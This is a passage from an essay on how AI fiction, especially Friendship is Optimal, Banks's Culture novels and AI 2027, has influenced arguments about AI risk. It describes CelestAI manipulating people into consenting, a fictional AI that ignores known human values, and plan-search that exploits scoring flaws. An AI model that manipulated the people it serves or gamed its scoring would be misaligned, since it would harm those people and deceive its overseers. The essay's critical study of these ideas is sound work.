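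In "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient" (2022), Nate Soares grades futures on a finer scale, from strong utopia to strong dystopia, with grades such as "conscious meh" in between. At the time, Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found. He thinks humanity can't reach the best futures without superintelligence, but that most ways of getting it won't lead there. In discussing which futures to aim for, he links to *Amputation of Destiny*, where Yudkowsky worries about the Minds.

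CelestAI is hard to place on a scale like this. Someone who adds up happiness might put her near the top because she fills whole galaxies with contented minds, while someone who thinks the aliens had a right to their planets might put her below an AI that wiped out humanity and then broke down before it reached anybody else. Writers who call her outcome "survivable" have usually taken the viewpoint of the humans she keeps.

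The Eldraeverse post *Friendship is Optimal* uses CelestAI as a perfect example of what follows from a very small mistake in building a god. It considers the humans she rules lucky, but expresses horror that she makes thinking beings as instruments for satisfying other people's values.

One LessWrong commenter has gone further and argued that CelestAI is more probable than a paperclip maximiser. The commenter reasons that people discuss *My Little Pony* online far more than paperclips, so an AI that learns from the internet should be more likely to adopt a goal involving ponies. This confuses a system's knowledge with its goals. The internet also contains a great deal about murder, but a language model doesn't acquire the goal of killing people by learning to summarise detective novels. The commenter's stronger argument is that more people would try to build CelestAI than a paperclip maximiser,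 since she at least pays attention to human beings.

### What the companions are for

In the story, CelestAI makes friends and lovers for people because this satisfies them. "Varieties of Doom", an essay posted on LessWrong in November 2025, suggests a second reason. It divides the fear of AI into seven layers, and the outermost is the fear that machines will one day satisfy every human desire, including the desire for company, better than another human could. Even if the machines were generous, people would have to live with being worse than them at everything, and perhaps alone, since their friends would rather spend time with the machines.

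CelestAI could be everybody's friend herself, and she is better company than any pony. According to the essay, she doesn't do this because people would come to resent her. We tolerate geniuses now mostly because they are somewhere else and we don't have to compete with them socially. By surrounding each person with companions of roughly their own ability, CelestAI lets them forget that something vastly superior arranges everything they see.

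This adds to Iceman's story but fits it well. It also reverses Yudkowsky's objection. He wanted people to keep the leading role, without superior minds acting alongside them. CelestAI makes people feel they have that role by staying out of sight, and someone inside a shard might find it hard to tell the two arrangements apart. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* proposed something similar as a solution to the loss of purpose. Superintelligences would run simulated adventures for each person, with digital companions who had false memories and a temperament that would make them glad of the experience when they learned the truth. The commenter presented this as good news and didn't mention CelestAI.

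The essay is less consistent about what the companions are. At one point it describes them as full people who matter as much as the uploaded humans, but a few sentences later it describes everyone in Equestria as CelestAI in disguise. If Butterscotch has her own mind, David has a real partner whom somebody else designed for him. If CelestAI is still playing her, as in the game, he is alone with his ruler. He can't test which is true, because a good enough performance would look the same as a person. This is about as close as the essay comes to the question of detection, and it moves on quickly.

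The essay is sharper about how such stories affect readers. It claims that *Friendship is Optimal*, though nominally horror, mainly makes people want to live in pony heaven or merge with something like Prime Intellect. It also argues that the story, along with other writing from the same circle, has encouraged the belief that AI will bring either heaven or hell and nothing in between. In the hopeful version, people live on an allowance from CelestAI and play increasingly elaborate games, partly to forget that humanity no longer has a future outside her care. Caroline Hubert has a similar complaint about life under Prime Intellect. However, the essay cites no survey to support its claim about readers, and the even split in their reactions counts against it.

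### Banks's admirers in the technology industry

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also admires the Culture. He discusses *The Player of Games* near the end of "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), his essay on how AI could improve the world. He describes how Gurgeh beats the emperor at a game that a brutal society designed around its own values. Amodei takes this to mean that fairness, cooperation and curiosity can win even in a contest designed to reward ruthlessness. He thinks they also tend to win in history, because each small decision in their favour brings people together.

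Amodei leaves out the blackmail and deception that Special Circumstances used to get Gurgeh to the board. Somebody could just as easily use the novel to argue that decent values win when a ruthless secret service works for them. It can't be strong evidence for either view, because Banks decided who would win the game. It does work as an illustration, which may be all Amodei wants. Earlier in the same essay, he complains that people who discuss radical AI futures often sound too much like science fiction, which makes outsiders take them less seriously and introduces unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

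Other technology owners have shown publicly that they like Banks. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in 2018 that he was a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described best. His company SpaceX lands its boosters on barges named after two ships in *The Player of Games*, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*. "Neural lace", an early name for the kind of brain implant his company Neuralink develops, is also Banks's term. Mark Zuckerberg picked *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015, and Jeff Bezos called the series a personal favourite when Amazon planned to film *Consider Phlebas*.

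These are odd admirers for a society without money or owners. They may like the starships and overlook the politics, or they may expect the politics to follow once machines have made everything cheap, and the name of a barge doesn't show which. None of these tributes addresses Horza and Balveda's question of how anyone outside could know whether to trust the Minds.

### Arguing from invented cases

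Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of argument a year before he wrote about the Culture. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), he says that when he brings up advanced AI, people immediately mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They reason from these stories as if they were past cases, even though they don't believe the stories are prophecies.

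He thinks this is a mistake because authors choose events to make a good story, so even a careful novel isn't an attempt at a forecast. A novelist also has to settle on one outcome, while an honest forecaster would spread the probability over many and often admit to not knowing. Suppose a plot depends on ten developments, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole plot then has about an 11% chance, even though every step looks likely. Readers who have just watched it unfold will probably guess higher. Starting from the film and then correcting for its silliest parts doesn't help much, because people usually correct too little.

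In 2023, a LessWrong commenter made a harsher version of the charge. The commenter claimed that much writing about AI catastrophe is in effect good fan fiction, and that a large share of the people who worry about it were drawn in by two stories, *Friendship is Optimal* and Yudkowsky's own fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The commenter concluded that the whole case for doom rests on fiction and can therefore be dismissed.

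Somebody replied that this account of where the ideas came from seemed pretty clearly false. Another reader, who does expect disaster, said they had deliberately avoided the Harry Potter story for this reason and that they read little fiction of any kind. The original commenter then made a weaker claim, that many people probably found the site through the stories and that standards of discussion had suffered.

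The weaker claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence about whether the arguments are sound. Suppose 400 of a forum's 1,000 members came through fiction. If 80% of those 400 fear a catastrophe and 70% of the others do, then 74% of the forum is afraid, and fiction can account for at most four percentage points of that. If the figures are 90% and 20%, three-quarters of the frightened members came through fiction, and the commenter's suspicion is much more plausible. Nobody in the discussion had such figures. Even the second result could mean that people who already feared machines sought out stories about them. A person can also meet an argument in a bad novel and later find that it is sound without the novel's help.

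A better defence of the stories is that they can serve as thought experiments, which don't need to be likely. CelestAI is a counterexample to the claim that an AI which must always obtain consent can't do people much harm. She obeys the rule, and Lars still ends up drunk, miserable and then altered. Hasbro will probably never commission such a machine, but the counterexample only requires that her behaviour follow from the rule, and anybody can check that by going through the steps.

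The defence has limits. A counterexample shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it would. It also fails if the plot depends on something that couldn't happen. If CelestAI's power of persuasion were impossible, her story would be weak evidence about consent rules for machines that could exist. And an author can't work out in detail what a superior mind would do. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* remarked that Banks had only a human brain on which to run his superintelligences. A real superintelligence could find options that Banks never thought of.

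People in the same discussion forgot this. Yudkowsky complained that Subliming, the process by which advanced civilisations leave the material universe, made nonsense of the earlier books. If the Culture and the Idirans could have become so much more intelligent, why didn't one of them do it and win the war? A reader objected that Sublimed beings stop caring about wars. Another pointed to a Sublimed species in *Consider Phlebas*, and Yudkowsky, who had just reread the book, replied that Banks never uses the word there. He said he refused to regard *Excession* as canon. The only facts they could discover were what Banks decided and when. Yudkowsky conceded that the argument's relevance was questionable, since it was about an invented world.

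Yudkowsky uses the Culture to find out what people want, so his main argument doesn't depend on whether such a society could exist. A commenter he addresses as Robin, evidently the economist Robin Hanson, whose blog carried the essay, thought Yudkowsky's tastes in futures differed greatly from most people's and asked what use there was in hearing someone's wish list. Yudkowsky answered that when people disagree about what is worth having for its own sake, there may be nothing to offer except images that bring a preference to mind.

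Someone who has never imagined life among the Minds can't know whether they would object to it, so a vivid description helps. But the description can also influence their answer. Yudkowsky compared life among the Minds to Narnia, where the lion makes the children look useless. If he had compared the Minds to a good hospital, which also does for people what they can't do for themselves, some readers would probably have answered differently.

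### What Iceman took back

The best-known retreat is *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, in which the pony story's author wrote, "Nothing looks like CelestAI!" CelestAI, the machine in his story, has a fixed goal, draws up plans and picks whichever one serves the goal best. The AI systems that companies had built by 2023 did nothing like that. Language models predicted the next word based on their training text, and image generators cleaned up noise until it resembled pictures from their training. "None of these things are agents!" he added. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, also seemed to have picked up human values from its training text alone.

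He was annoyed that a community so proud of its reasoning hadn't noticed its predictions failing. In one scene, a rival AI learns about happiness from pictures of smiling people and draws a badly wrong conclusion, which leads to the plague that CelestAI prevents. He says he took this idea directly from the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays.

His remark about agents is out of date. Programmers now run language models in a loop, in which the model chooses a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser, and uses the result to choose the next one. Companies sell such systems to write and test software with little supervision. Some such systems already existed when he wrote. Earlier in 2023, a research system called Voyager used GPT-4 to choose its own goals in the video game *Minecraft* and write code to reach them. It would be hard to describe Voyager without mentioning goals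 and plans.

Today's agents also differ from CelestAI, who has one permanent aim and understands everybody. They mostly work on tasks people give them, and they often misread what those people want. Developers can read the reasoning that many agents write down as they work, though it isn't always a faithful record. Byerley would have valued that kind of access.

Predicting words and making plans are also easier to combine than Iceman's description suggests. A programmer can ask a language model to propose many plans, score them and carry out the best. "Varieties of Doom", which considers his retraction premature, points out that a model with kindly habits can still end up doing something unkind this way if the search is extensive enough. Suppose one plan in ten thousand exploits a flaw in the scoring and so gets the top score. Even if the model proposing the plans stays equally well-meaning,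 the chance of choosing such a plan rises with the number of plans, from about 0.1% with ten plans to 63% with ten thousand and more than 99.9% with a hundred thousand.

His point about values has held up better. Hanna had to write CelestAI's goal and her definition of a human being by hand, and the disaster follows from the wording. Nobody wrote a definition of kindness for GPT-4, so that mistake is less likely with systems of its type. But a machine can know what people value without being moved by it. The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" knows exactly how people would have wanted it programmed and doesn't care, and CelestAI uses what she knows about Lars to persuade him. GPT-4's good answers about right and wrong showed that it had learned what people think, but they were weaker evidence of what it would do with more power, since either a steward or a keeper would have learned the same answers.

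### How much the stories have influenced anyone

Fiction's influence is easy to exaggerate, because people who worry about the same thing often sound alike. The best evidence is a writer naming a story and building an argument on it. A writer's own account of being influenced comes next, since people can be wrong about what shaped their opinions. Shared vocabulary shows only that a writer has heard of a book, or has heard from someone who has, and resemblance alone shows very little.

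| Use | Evidence of influence | Which doubt it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on the Minds, in *Amputation of Destiny* | Explicit citation, at length | Worth |
| Soares on ranking futures | A link to Yudkowsky's essay | Worth |
| "Varieties of Doom" on CelestAI's companions | Explicit citation | Mostly worth |
| Amodei on *The Player of Games* | Explicit citation, as an illustration | None directly |
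| Musk on the Culture | Personal testimony and borrowed names | None directly |
| Iceman, in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* | Personal testimony, but of theory shaping fiction | Motive |
| *AI 2027* and Williamson's humanoids | Resemblance only | Motive and conduct |

Even when a writer explicitly cites a story, it may have had little influence on their views. Yudkowsky already believed that people should grow in strength and make their own future, and the Culture gave him something to disagree with. He would probably have reached the same view without Banks, though he might not have come up with the phrase about main characters. The link in Soares's essay is even weaker evidence of Banks's influence, because Soares could accept Yudkowsky's point without having read any of the novels.

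*AI 2027*, in the last row, describes an AI that makes everyone comfortable and leaves them unable to resist it, much as Williamson's humanoids do. This resemblance isn't enough to show that Williamson influenced the scenario. The forecasters could have taken the idea from him or one of his many imitators, or reached it by asking what a patient machine would do, as Williamson presumably did in 1947.

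Most of the explicit uses in the table concern whether life under a benevolent AI would be worth having. Yudkowsky assumes that the Minds are kind, and "Varieties of Doom" takes CelestAI's aim as given. The narrators encourage this, because once Iceman has told readers what CelestAI's aim is, they can only argue about whether they would like the result. "The Evitable Conflict" leaves its Machines' aims uncertain, so it would be the obvious story for anyone interested in whether humans can tell if an AI is benevolent. Yet Asimov mostly comes up in this literature as the source of the Three Laws, or as an example of a distraction from what people should be thinking about.

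Alignment researchers try to detect deception by looking inside models, setting traps for them and reading their reasoning. They don't need fiction to do this. *AI 2027* is the main story that depicts this work. Its committee has to decide how to respond to ambiguous warning signs, and that scene is more useful to somebody facing such a decision than anything in *Friendship Is Optimal*.
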